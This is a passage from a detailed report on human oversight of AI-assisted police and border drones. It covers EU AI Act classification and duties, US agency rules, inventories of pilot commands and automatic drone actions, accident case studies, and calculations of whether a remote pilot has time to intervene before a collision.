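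The European Commission's *Biometrics* includes an example very close to the red jacket, in which police use video analytics to track a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline, without extracting or matching biometric features. The Commission excludes this from the biometric category, along with thermal cameras that merely detect people and drones that search a forest for a missing person without using biometric data.

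The law enforcement category might still cover the software. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* includes systems that use witness descriptions and other personal data to single out potential suspects. Software that only looks for the red jacket the shopkeeper described is probably outside the category, because it infers nothing else about the people wearing one, but software that combines the description with police records to choose the most likely robber is probably inside. In its *EU AI Act*, the law firm Gowling WLG interprets the draft guidelines as allowing regulators to treat connected AI systems as one. A force that linked such a suspect finder to a simple tracker might therefore have to treat the combination as high-risk.

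Border work is different because Annex III's border category covers detecting people as well as identifying them. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies an unmanned platform as high-risk if it flags human presence so that a patrol will respond. It also classifies a maritime system as high-risk if it tracks people to help a crew intercept them, even on the high seas. The same thermal detector could therefore fall under the high-risk rules over a border but not over a city. Even at the border, it would fall outside them if its alerts went only to a search and rescue centre.

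| What the software does | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Follows a suspect by clothing colour and body outline | Outside |
| Detects weapons, objects or unusual movements for police | Outside |
| Reads number plates to find a particular vehicle | Outside |
| Singles out suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data | High-risk, law enforcement |
| Compares faces seen from a distance with a database | High-risk, biometrics, where the law permits it at all |
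| Infers anger from posture, gait and face | High-risk, biometrics |
| Flags people near a border so that a patrol responds | High-risk, border control |
| Detects obstacles, including people, only to avoid a collision | Outside; aviation law deals with it |

Some of these distinctions look fragile. The Commission treats a police camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition, and hence high-risk, but not software that detects a fighting stance. A vendor might sell much the same product under either description. The intended purpose decides the classification, so an assessor needs the vendor's instructions and sales material as well as the technical description. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk, so a force can't avoid that category by pointing to its pilot.

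The Commission has a reason to keep the category narrow. Every high-risk system requires paperwork and testing, and a thermal camera that finds a lost walker hardly needs the same controls as a system that ranks suspects. That reason is less convincing for a tracker that directs armed officers to somebody, because the stranger in the second red jacket is in the same danger whether the software mismatched a face or clothing.

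If the tracker is outside the high-risk category, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires the force to give anyone authority over it. The Act's general provision on AI literacy still applies, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI they used, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A force would still be wise to adopt the five items in Article 14 for its tracker.

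### Two people to confirm an identity

The Act has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

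The rule then makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Nearly everyone who might fly such a system on police or border missions works in these areas, but the exception isn't automatic. An agency that relies on one person should be able to cite the law that allows it, and without such a law it needs a second person.

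The best argument for the exception is speed, since a suspect can disappear while the pilot looks for a colleague. However, the two-person rule is fairly easy to meet. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the system's operator can be one of the two people, they can come from different organisations, and automatic logs may be enough to record their checks. In a staffed crime centre, both checks could take seconds. A lone agent at a remote border post at night has a better case for an exception. Even with two people, a second check adds little if the screen already shows a name and the first person's approval.

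Police must also establish that they may use the technique. The Act largely prohibits live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Mishcon de Reya lists some of the exceptions, including a search for a person suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. When police search recorded images for a particular suspect, Article 26 generally requires them to request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority no later than 48 hours after the event. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the match.

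### When the duties start, and the AI that flies the drone

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26 to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervision were late. A system on the market or in service before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A border agency that bought its detection software in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore operate it until 2 August 2030 without a named overseer under Article 26.

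Software that steers the aircraft may be high-risk under a separate rule in the Act, which covers AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products that need an independent assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat preventing physical harm as a safety function, so obstacle-avoidance software may well count as a safety component. These product-related rules apply from 2 August 2028.

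For aircraft, though, the duties mostly come through aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules under the civil aviation regulation, and that aviation authorities keep their existing role. The 2026 amendment extended this obligation to seven more articles of that regulation. The obligation covers the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, but not the one that contains Article 26. Future aviation rules may therefore require a usable override without requiring a police force to assign a competent person to it.

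The civil aviation regulation excludes state flights, so a police force that buys an ordinary commercial drone might have no duty under those rules to staff the controls properly. It would still benefit from whatever the manufacturer had to build into the drone.

### In the United States, local orders matter most

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set baseline rules for federal agencies such as CBP in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for these systems and train their operators. Agencies had a year to adopt the required practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

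Much depends on the meaning of "principal basis". If tracking software draws a trail and agents drive to the end of it, the trail seems to qualify. CBP could more easily argue that a radar dot doesn't qualify if an analyst must identify it before anyone moves.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, issued its own AI directive, 139-08, which barred staff from using an AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action such as an arrest. An agent who reaches the marked group at night therefore needs some other reason to arrest them. The directive gives the agent a ground for rejecting the alert, but it doesn't establish who can withdraw the alert for everybody else on the radio. An assessor should ask CBP which versions of both documents applied on the day of the flight. The assessor should also search the department's public inventory of AI uses,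 by function and system name as well as the word "drone", to find out whether the department classed the software as high-impact.

Neither document binds a city police department. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) cites two counts of US police departments with drones, one of at least 1,500 and the other of at least 6,000. He criticises the FAA for refusing to adopt privacy protections against drone surveillance. The ACLU campaigns on the subject, but his criticism is consistent with the FAA's rules, which concern where and how a drone flies.

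Local police remain subject to the Constitution's limits on searches and seizures, and to state law. California, for instance, requires an elected body such as the city council to approve a police department's drone policy. Residents can read the policy and object to it at a meeting, though it may not cover AI alerts. In most places, pilots' power to reject an alert will come from their department's own orders, so a chief can easily grant or revoke it.

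### Three powers over the red jacket

In the police version of the red jacket case, the remote pilot may stop the flight. The same pilot operates the camera, so the pilot should also be able to end the tracking without asking permission. A supervisor may also order the tracking to stop.

The department needs to issue an explicit order giving the pilot the power to withdraw the alert. If the pilot notices that the person who came out from under the bridge has white shoes, while the robber's were black, the pilot should be able to tell the officers that the identification is withdrawn. The officers should have to acknowledge this before they approach anyone. The incident commander may send them to look elsewhere or have them keep their distance. An officer who has already reached the stranger can decline to make the stop, and may no longer have lawful grounds for it.

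In the border version, the pilot keeps authority over the aircraft, while the analyst who marked the group should have the power to delete the mark and withdraw the report. The commander on the ground can recall the agents. At an EU border, the agency will have to give someone authority over the detection software once Article 26 applies. A European city police force with a simple clothing tracker may have no such duty, and could send officers after the second person in a red jacket without having decided who is allowed to call them back.

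## List the pilot's commands and the aircraft's automatic actions

A remote pilot can act only through the commands that the control station offers, so an assessor needs a list of them. The assessor can start with the edition of the manufacturer's manual that matches the drone's installed software. Skydio (2026) first issued the manual for its X10 drone and rooftop dock in October 2025 and had revised it five times by July 2026, so a printed copy in the control room may well be out of date. The flight approval may restrict some commands, for example by setting a maximum height. The force's emergency procedures show which commands its pilots will try first.

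For each command, the assessor records whether it works in every flight mode, which link carries it, and what software may block or delay it. A second list covers *contingency actions*, the preset responses a drone carries out automatically, such as returning home after it loses contact. The most important detail to record for each action is whether the pilot can cancel it.

Some controls change what the software may do later. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a research system for emergency responders in which "stop tracking" is a direct command, while a separate permission determines whether a drone may start tracking without human confirmation. If a pilot stops the tracking but leaves the permission in place, the drone may later start tracking someone else without asking the pilot.

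The list also has to name the control station, because two stations for the same drone may offer different commands. According to DJI's *Live Flight Controls/Remote Control*, when somebody flies a Matrice 4 through the cloud, the joystick, return-home button and emergency stop on its hand controller no longer work, so an officer at the scene could not use that controller to stop the drone.

### Skydio's interface for one to four drones

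*The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) describes an interface that lets one police pilot supervise up to four X10 drones. Each drone has a panel with its video, flight controls and alerts, and a map shows all the drones. Routing software called Pathfinder flies a drone to its destination with little input from the pilot, taking into account terrain, structures and altitude limits. The pilot can switch to any drone with one click and fly it manually. The pilot can also use "Fleet Commands" to pause every drone at once, make them all descend if a low-flying aircraft is near, or send them all back to land.

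Both writers work for Skydio, so these are vendor claims. The writers also say the automatic contingency actions respond safely "without increasing pilot workload", but offer no measurements. DroneXL (2026) noted that nobody had published the conditions of the FAA waivers with the announcement, so it isn't clear how much the approvals depend on these functions. A command to the whole fleet can also be wrong for some of the drones. For example, if a helicopter approaches and the pilot orders every drone down, one may be just above a roof.

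The manual is more useful for individual commands. "Return" makes the drone climb or descend to a preset height, fly to the dock and try up to 10 times to land in it. If it fails, it goes to a safe landing point the agency chose beforehand. "Land in place" brings the drone straight down, and the pilot can make small corrections from the keyboard. A second pilot can take over a drone in flight only if they aren't already operating another one. They may first have to approve the drone's identification broadcast.

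Software can also stop a drone when the pilot wants it to continue. Under Cloud Release 14, Skydio's April 2026 update, a docked drone may pause by itself when another docked Skydio drone is nearby, and the pilot gets an alert. The update doesn't cover drones flown by hand controller, so two Skydio drones at the same incident may not avoid each other.

Some controls are easy to misunderstand or trigger by accident. Pressing the dock's emergency stop doesn't interrupt a flight. The Shift key on the pilot's keyboard makes the drone descend, so Skydio tells pilots to turn off Sticky Keys, an accessibility setting that can activate Shift unintentionally.

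### Some failures take the controls away

As the X10's battery runs down, the pilot loses commands in stages. When the drone has just enough charge to get home, it displays a countdown and then returns unless the pilot cancels. If the pilot cancels and flies on, another warning appears about a minute before the drone lands wherever it is. At that point the software disables the return command and subject tracking. Skydio's *Emergency Procedures* (2024) describes a home button that makes the aircraft return immediately, but this doesn't apply when the battery is that low.

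It's unclear whether the pilot can cancel the final landing. One passage of the 2026 manual says the pilot can't, but another allows the pilot to cancel, move the drone away from water or traffic, and then resume the landing. Skydio's *RPIC Reference Card*, written for police pilots, also allows canceling but warns that it greatly increases the risk of collision. An agency should get a written answer from Skydio for its own software version before a pilot needs to cancel a landing.

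The X10 navigates by GPS and by its cameras, and can continue with either one. If it loses both, it can stay level but can't hold its position, so it drifts with the wind as it descends. A pilot using the hand controller can still steer it, but a pilot at the browser-based station used for docked drones can't steer it or cancel the landing unless GPS or camera navigation recovers. The department therefore gave up a way to intervene when it moved the pilot from the street to the crime centre.

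If the drone has a parachute, the remote pilot can still release it after this kind of failure, but the release may not work after an unrecoverable system error. Parachutes can also open unintentionally. During an emergency-service flight at Danbury, Essex, in 2019, one opened while the drone was hovering at about 54 metres. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found no malfunction when it tested the parachute system but could not rule out a false activation.

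The most drastic command is flight termination, which stops the motors and lets the drone fall. Skydio describes it for the hand controller, where the pilot holds two buttons for three seconds. An assessor should ask whether the pilot of a docked drone has an equivalent, and whether it depends on the same link and software as the other commands. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Investigation of an incident with a drone operated from a coastguard vessel* (2026) concerns a drone that, after eight flights without trouble that day, accelerated over a dock in Harstad, stopped responding to commands and hit a building. The cause is still under investigation, but a termination command sent the same way as the others might also have failed.

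### What happens when the link is lost

A drone and its control station exchange messages throughout a flight. If the drone receives none for a set time, its software treats the link as lost and starts a contingency action. The control station detects the loss separately, when position data and video stop arriving. Either direction can fail on its own, so a pilot may see live video after the drone has stopped receiving commands, or a frozen picture while commands are still getting through.

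The X10 can use a direct radio link to its dock and a mobile network, and if one fails, it switches to the other. If it loses both, it hovers for 10 seconds by default, though the agency can set this wait anywhere from zero to 300 seconds. The drone then flies back to the dock and tries for up to 30 seconds to reconnect. If it reconnects, it lands in the dock. Otherwise, it goes to the nearest safe landing point. The same sequence begins if the pilot's browser crashes or the control room loses power.

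Police radios can cause a lost link. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026) warns that Motorola, Kenwood and other high-powered radios within about 12 inches of an X10 hand controller can interfere with it and trigger an automatic return. A police officer flying a drone is quite likely to have a radio that close. Docked drones avoid this problem but may rely on a public mobile network. Skydio (2025) has asked mobile operators in the US, Canada and Japan to offer priority access for drones, which suggests that ordinary service isn't always good enough.

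During a lost link, the drone cannot receive the pilot's commands and follows its stored instructions instead. If the pilot pressed "pause" just as the link failed, the pilot may not know whether the drone received the command. The pilot can still warn air traffic control and nearby officers, and have somebody clear the landing area. Once the link returns, the pilot can give the drone new commands if it has enough charge left to carry them out.

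Someone therefore has to check the stored instructions before take-off, while it is still possible to change them. By default, Skydio's hand-flown X10 returns at 200 feet above the launch point, and it retraces its outward path only if the operator has selected that option, so a 250-foot crane could be in its way. Obstacle avoidance might prevent a collision, but Skydio tells pilots to turn it off in rain, and it doesn't work in low-light mode unless the drone is using a night-vision attachment.

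The landing place also needs checking. Under an older Skydio procedure, the drone lands at the operator's chosen home point or, if none is set, at the last place where it tracked a subject. For an agency that still uses that software, this second location could be near the suspect.

### The police drone that could not fly home

An aircraft can receive and accept a command without producing the result the pilot wanted. On 19 November 2020, a Dorset Police pilot was flying a DJI Matrice 210 over Poole at about 400 feet when it began to drift away. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reconstructs the flight from the drone's data.

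One of the two batteries disconnected 24 seconds after take-off, probably because the pilot had not pushed it fully into place. In response to the drop in power, the software limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of the normal 25. A quadcopter moves forward by tilting, so the limit reduced its top speed. The forecast wind was 24 mph, but the actual wind was mostly between 25 and 35 mph, with a peak of 39.

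Seven minutes into the flight, the drone entered return-to-home mode, 633 metres from the pilot, but still made no progress against the wind. The pilot followed the force's emergency procedure and switched to sport mode, which normally permits a steeper tilt. The switch cancelled the return, and the hidden tilt limit still applied. Pressing the return-to-home button again did nothing, and neither did the observer's second controller. At 8 minutes 28 seconds, the link failed. Losing the link should have triggered another return, but the wind still prevented it. The drone eventually began an automatic landing on low battery, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a first-floor balcony. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB concluded that the propellers could have seriously injured anyone standing there.

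DJI's manual didn't mention the tilt limit, so an inventory based on the manual would have been wrong about this drone. The AAIB recommended that DJI publish the limit. It also criticised the warnings on the pilot's screen. When the wind passed the manufacturer's limit, the app repeated its earlier advice to fly with caution instead of telling the pilot to land. The battery message included an instruction to land as soon as possible, but the pilot didn't remember seeing it, and none of the alerts had a sound.

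Landing was probably the better command early on. The first wind warning appeared after 48 seconds, when the drone was only 181 metres away, and a drone can descend without flying faster than the wind. The entry for "return" therefore needs a wind limit and an alternative for when the drone cannot make headway. Dorset Police have since replaced the aircraft with a newer DJI model that displays the wind speed.

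### A border aircraft cannot stop and hover

The MQ-9 has fixed wings, so it must keep moving to stay in the air. Its pilot can order it to circle but cannot make it hover beside an obstacle, and needs a runway to land it normally. Commands can travel by direct radio link near the ground station, but farther away they go by satellite, which adds some delay.

The pilot also has more direct control over the machinery than an X10 pilot, including the engine's fuel supply, and so can do more damage. UAS Vision's *USAF MQ-9 Crash in Romania Attributed to Pilot Error* reports that the crew in a 2022 US Air Force accident relied on incorrect indications and misdiagnosed the emergency. The pilot cut the fuel, which left the aircraft without the thrust it needed to recover. A CBP pilot had accidentally cut the fuel to the same type of aircraft near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. The inventory should mark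 any command that the pilot may be unable to undo.

An MQ-9's lost-link plan generally has to cover a long route as well as the landing. The aircraft may travel hundreds of miles during a shift, so a path home that was safe in the first hour might later cross busy airspace. The crew needs to update the stored plan as the search moves, and the assessor should check the version on board at the time in question against the procedures in the COA. Automatic landings also have physical limits. According to UAS Vision's *Unexpected Gust of Wind Caused Drone-Helicopter Crash in South Korea*, gusts disrupted the emergency landing of an army Heron, which hit a helicopter.

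Frontex lost a Heron 1 southeast of Crete on 24 August 2023. Naftemporiki's *A Frontex drone crashed in sea area southeast of Crete* repeated a television report that the aircraft lost contact with its ground station, lost altitude and fell into the sea. Kourousis, in *Request for Final Investigation Report*, quotes a November 2023 letter in which a Frontex director attributed the loss primarily to an engine failure and said the final report confirmed this. Frontex refused to release that report. According to *Third crash of Israeli Frontex drone* (2026), nobody could recover the wreckage, and the cause remains unclear.

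The letter is the nearest thing to an official finding. It doesn't establish whether the engine failed before the link, or whether the pilot could still send commands afterwards, so we don't know what part the pilot played. More evidence may come from another Heron 1, which came down off Malta in April 2026. The Maltese military told the German newspaper *nd* that the wreckage had been recovered and was being examined.

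### Limits that a pilot can remove

A *geofence* is a software boundary that keeps a drone inside or outside an area. An altitude cap limits how high it can fly. Both can block a pilot's command, but on some systems the pilot can remove them. DroneSense, which sells remote-operation software to public agencies, advertises "tactical and emergency modes" in which the pilot can lift geofences and altitude restrictions to fly manually into a tunnel or building, even without GPS.

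There are good reasons to let a drone override its preset safety rules. A boundary drawn last month may stop a drone from avoiding a crane that went up last week. Agrawal and colleagues give a maritime example in which a drone that has found someone in the water ignores its automatic low-battery return. It stays until its battery is empty, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon. Losing the drone is worth it if nobody else is near enough to help.

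An override is more dangerous when the limit protects somebody the pilot can't see. Player and Stoltz explain that more than 1,100 US public-safety organisations have approval to fly drones without a full detect-and-avoid system at up to 200 feet, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. Their drones instead carry a receiver for ADS-B, the position signal that many crewed aircraft broadcast. If the pilot removes a 200-foot cap to climb over a crane, the drone is more likely to meet a helicopter, and the receiver can't detect one that isn't broadcasting. The drone may also have no legal permission to fly above 200 feet, even though the software allows it.

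A drone that loses its link inside a building may have no clear path home. For each limit, the inventory should list who may remove it and whether it is restored automatically after the flight. The inventory should also record whether a limit the pilot has removed still applies during an automatic return.

### The inventory for the red jacket

This section assumes that the red jacket drone is a docked X10 with a parachute and a 200-foot altitude cap, and that its pilot controls it through a browser in the crime centre. Every command below needs both the pilot's internet connection and the drone's radio or mobile link, unless the table lists another route.

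| Command | Works in every mode? | Link | What may refuse or delay it | In the red jacket case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No; unavailable in an emergency landing | Radio or mobile | Momentum, strong wind | Best first response to the crane |
| Change altitude | No; unavailable in an emergency landing | Radio or mobile | Altitude cap, geofence | The cap may block a climb over the crane |
| Take manual control | No; unavailable in an emergency landing | Radio or mobile | Takeover prompts for a second pilot | Lets the pilot steer round the crane; "one click" is Skydio's claim |
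| Return | No; unavailable shortly before a low-battery landing | Radio or mobile | Strong wind, low battery | The crane may be on the way home |
| Land in place | No; the pilot cannot direct an emergency landing | Radio or mobile | Wind may push the drone sideways | Only if the ground below is clear |
| Release parachute | No; may fail after a system error | Radio or mobile | Parachute fault, too little height | Last resort if the drone is out of control |
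| Terminate flight | Documented for the hand controller | Controller's own link | Three-second hold | Ask whether the remote pilot has an equivalent |
| Stop tracking | Confirm for the installed version | Radio or mobile | The software may start tracking again if it still has permission | Use when the identification is in doubt, then check that the drone holds its position |

The drone's own actions need a separate table, since several of them begin without a command and continue whether or not the pilot agrees.

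| Event | What the drone does | Can the pilot stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both links fail | Hovers for the preset time, then returns | Only after a link comes back |
| Battery reaches the level needed to get home | Returns after a countdown | Yes, during the countdown |
| Battery becomes critical | Lands where it is | Skydio's documents conflict |
| GPS and visual navigation both fail | Descends and drifts with the wind | Not from the browser; the parachute may still work |
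| Unrecoverable system error | Descends and drifts with the wind | No; the parachute may not work either |
| Another docked Skydio drone comes near | May pause | Ask Skydio |

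## Calculate whether there is time to intervene

"Pause" is the right command near the crane, but it is useless if the drone gets there before the pilot presses the key. An assessor can check this by comparing the time left before harm with the time that the pilot and the aircraft need to prevent it. The pilot can intervene only if:

*time to harm > display delay + noticing + deciding + entering the command + link delay + manoeuvre*

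The clock starts when the drone's sensors or alerting system could first detect the hazard.

| Term | What it covers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | From the first possible detection to the collision | Divide the distance by the closing speed, using the fastest aircraft likely in the area |
| Display delay | Until the picture or alert reaches the pilot's screen | Film a running clock with the drone's camera, then photograph the clock and the pilot's screen together |
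| Noticing | Until the pilot realises that something is wrong | Stage the hazard unannounced in a simulator and record the pilot's gaze or first remark |
| Deciding | Until the pilot reaches for a control | Use the same exercise |
| Entering the command | From the first key press to the last | Read the control station's log |
| Link delay | Until the drone receives the command | Compare the logs of the station and the drone, with their clocks matched |
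| Manoeuvre | Until the drone is out of danger | Fly the manoeuvre with the usual equipment on board, in wind |

Average times are a poor guide, because a pilot who is fast enough on average may still be too late in a third of emergencies. Adding up the slowest value for every term usually overstates the delay, because the slowest values rarely occur together. If the force can stage the whole sequence, it should time that as well as each part.

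### Network delay is usually the smallest item

In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone using a commercial 5G network in Sivas, Turkey, and a private one in Trondheim, Norway. On the public network, video took 78 milliseconds on average to reach the ground station, with a 95th percentile of 105 and a 99th of 118. A command and its acknowledgement together took 98 milliseconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 150 and a 99th of 175. The private network was steadier, with 99th percentiles of 55 milliseconds for video and 76 for commands.

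These figures leave out some of the delay. Video timing started in the drone's software, so the camera may add a little, and a drone can acknowledge a command before it starts to move. The public flights stayed between about 5 and 25 metres up and within 100 metres, much lower and closer than most police missions.

Height matters because a higher drone is in view of more mobile masts and keeps switching between them. Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured this over rural America on Verizon's 4G network in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*. About 20% of network round trips took 150 milliseconds or more. At roughly 80 to 130 metres above the ground, which includes the Dallas flight's height of 400 feet, the connection switched about every 8.5 seconds. Just over half of the in-flight switches shortened the delay, but the worst added 275 milliseconds.

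The same aircraft carried a terminal for Starlink, a network of satellites in low orbit, and 95% of round trips over that link took less than 50 milliseconds. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) found similar delays, but with spikes of up to 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds and occasional lost data. The longest delay, more than 800 milliseconds, occurred when Chintareddy and colleagues tilted the terminal 60 degrees to the south in a ground test. Ordinary banking in flight did not cause such delays. Their aircraft weighed more than 12 pounds, so this type of link probably suits border patrol drones better than small docked quadcopters.

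The satellites that relay commands to a distant MQ-9 are typically about 36,000 kilometres up. A signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down, so sending video to the pilot and a command back takes at least half a second, plus any processing time.

Even the slow results are mostly well under a second. In the slowest 1% of cases, moving from the public 5G network to the private one would have saved about 0.16 seconds in total, which hardly justifies paying for a private network for the sake of emergency commands. Picture quality may matter more. The public network carried an average of 5.6 megabits of video a second, against a target of 10, and a pilot can easily lose more than 0.16 seconds working out what a blurred shape is. All this assumes the link isn't lost.

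### How quickly pilots respond to a traffic alert

*Detect and avoid* means the equipment and procedures that find other aircraft and keep the drone clear of them. NASA tested how well pilots do their part in a series of simulations, and the results helped a standards committee write requirements for large drones. The pilot watches traffic on a map. When another aircraft is about to come too close, an alert appears, and the pilot chooses a new heading or altitude and sends it to the drone.

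These studies used a wide boundary for "too close", originally 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with an extra allowance for fast approaches. NASA counted a near mid-air collision only within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a pilot who lost separation hadn't necessarily come near a collision.

*Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations in Support of SC-228 Minimum Operational Performance Standards Development* (Fern, 2017) summarises the early experiments. In one that compared basic and advanced displays, pilots took 38 seconds on average to send their final correction, and lost separation in 44% of the encounters in which the simulation predicted a loss. In a second experiment, these figures fell to 15 seconds and 13%. In the third, some displays had coloured bands that showed which headings and altitudes to avoid, and pilots lost separation only 4% of the time.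 With one version of the bands, they never lost it. NASA changed more than the displays between experiments, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the bands, but within the third experiment pilots did significantly better with bands than with traffic information alone.

*Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System* (Rorie, Fern and colleagues, 2017) then tested the draft standard with 16 active-duty military drone pilots. They flew a simulated MQ-9 over northern California while answering chat messages and dealing with system faults. When the first alert was urgent, they typically sent a command within 8.1 seconds if the traffic appeared on the same display as the flight controls, and within 11.9 seconds if it was on a separate screen. They lost separation in 16 of 466 encounters, and had less than 25 seconds' notice in 11 of those 16.

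In the other five cases, the pilots had time and still failed. Two turned too little or the wrong way, and two sent the aircraft to an altitude that had become unsafe while they were entering the command. The fifth had two maps oriented in different directions. Four of the five failures happened with the separate screen. That is too few to prove much, but it may matter to police pilots who have traffic on one monitor and controls on another.

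Entering the command takes about as long as deciding to act. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) reports that pilots took an average of 3.8 to 4.8 seconds to start responding to an urgent alert, depending on the display, and another 4.2 to 6.1 seconds to enter and send a heading or altitude. Fern suspected that the pilots were responding nearly as fast as those controls allowed.

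Earlier warning helped pilots far more than faster reactions. Monk (2020), in *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons with Different Low Size, Weight and Power Sensor Ranges*, had nine active-duty pilots fly a smaller simulated drone whose radar detected other aircraft at different distances. The new separation boundary was also smaller, at 2,200 feet horizontally. Pilots answered urgent alerts in about 7 seconds at every detection range. They lost separation in 72% of encounters with detection at 1.5 nautical miles, 17% at 2, 3% at 2.5 and none at 3. NASA recommended a minimum detection range of 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres).

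These people were military pilots with hundreds of hours of experience, flying aeroplanes at several thousand feet, and none of them worked in a police control room. They also knew to expect conflicts. Monk's pilots met four in each 45-minute session, whereas a police pilot might go months without one and then meet a helicopter while describing a suspect to armed officers. In a related study by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, the 12 pilots called their performance "as good as it gets" and thought that fatigue on long shifts, link delay and a busier radio could slow real responses.

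However, a quadcopter can stop or drop straight down, and the pilot may need to press only one key to make it do so. In many places the pilot also has no air traffic controller to consult, a step that added about 10 seconds in NASA's tests. Quadcopter pilots may therefore enter a command faster than the pilots in NASA's tests, although they probably take longer to notice a problem.

The comparison is closer for CBP's MQ-9 because Rorie's pilots flew a simulated version of it. Fern's time budget for such aircraft allows about 15 seconds for the pilot, 10 for air traffic control and 30 for the manoeuvre. These steps must be finished about 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so the radar has to detect the other aircraft about 8 nautical miles away.

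### A helicopter at two kilometres

Suppose the red jacket drone has permission to fly at 120 metres, and a helicopter approaches at the same height. The two close at 75 metres a second. If the pilot's system issues an alert when they are 2 kilometres apart, the pilot has 26.7 seconds before they would meet.

Under the first set of assumptions, the alert takes 1 second to appear. The pilot needs 5 seconds to notice it and 5 more to decide and press the key, and the command takes 1 second to reach the drone. The drone then takes 15 seconds to descend 60 metres at 4 metres a second. The total is 27 seconds, so the pilot is 0.3 seconds too late.

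Whether an intervention is too late depends on what it is meant to prevent. The drone would still be almost 59 metres below the helicopter as it passed. But if the pilot had been looking at another screen for 8 more seconds, the drone would have descended only 27 metres, and the rotor wash might be a danger even without a collision. The remaining distance is worth recording, as well as whether the pilot passed the test.

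Measured values can replace some of the assumptions. On public 5G, 0.2 seconds is a cautious figure for the command. Keeping the full second for the alert makes sense because traffic guidance may refresh only once a second. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard detect-and-avoid system, ACAS Xu, that refreshes at this rate. Rorie's response times replace the 10 seconds assumed for noticing and deciding. The descent stays at 15 seconds until someone measures it on the actual drone.

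The total falls to 24.3 seconds when traffic and controls are on one display, leaving the pilot 2.4 seconds to spare. A separate traffic screen raises it to 28.1 seconds, which is 1.4 seconds too late. These are typical times for alert military pilots, so a department with a 2.4-second margin should expect some of its pilots to intervene too late on a bad day.

The example's goal is also easier to meet than NASA's, because a drone 60 metres below a helicopter is still well inside the 450-foot (137-metre) vertical limit. Two kilometres is shorter than any range Monk and colleagues tested. They judged that a detection range of 1 nautical mile, slightly less than 2 kilometres, would not give an operator enough time to detect the conflict, choose a response and carry it out.

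### Which change buys the most time

The table changes one thing at a time from the original assumptions.

| Change | Seconds needed | Seconds available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 26.7 | −0.3 |
| Slow but realistic 5G delays replace both 1-second delays | 25.3 | 26.7 | +1.4 |
| The station offers the descent as a ready-made command | 22.0 | 26.7 | +4.7 |
| The drone flies 30 metres lower | 19.5 | 26.7 | +7.2 |
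| The drone descends automatically | 16.0 | 26.7 | +10.7 |
| The alert comes at 3 kilometres | 27.0 | 40.0 | +13.0 |

In one simulation in Fern's 2016 paper, pilots took around 8 seconds to enter a manoeuvre themselves, but about 3 seconds when the system had already loaded a suggestion into the controls. The ready-made command therefore saved about 5 seconds. A pilot who can descend by holding down one key may already save most of that time.

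An earlier alert helps most, and each extra kilometre of detection range adds 13 seconds. If the helicopter broadcasts its position by ADS-B, the force may only need to change a setting, because a receiver can often pick up the signal from much farther away. If it doesn't broadcast, the drone or a ground station needs a sensor to detect it. Monk and colleagues cite flight tests in which compact sensors could reliably track another aircraft only within about 1 nautical mile. Those tests are around ten years old, and newer equipment may well do better, but the vendor should have to demonstrate the range with a real helicopter.

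The earlier the system alerts pilots, the more often it warns them about aircraft that would have turned away anyway. Fern notes that pilots then make more unnecessary manoeuvres. A pilot who has made many of these may respond more slowly to later alerts.

Right-of-way rules may soon change. Ryan reports that the proposed Part 108 would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving a heliport. According to DroneXL, more than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, and many older and recreational aircraft have no ADS-B transmitter. Having the right of way would not give the remote pilot more time to intervene, because a helicopter pilot will struggle to see a small drone in time to yield. The rule would help more if it led owners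 to fit transmitters.

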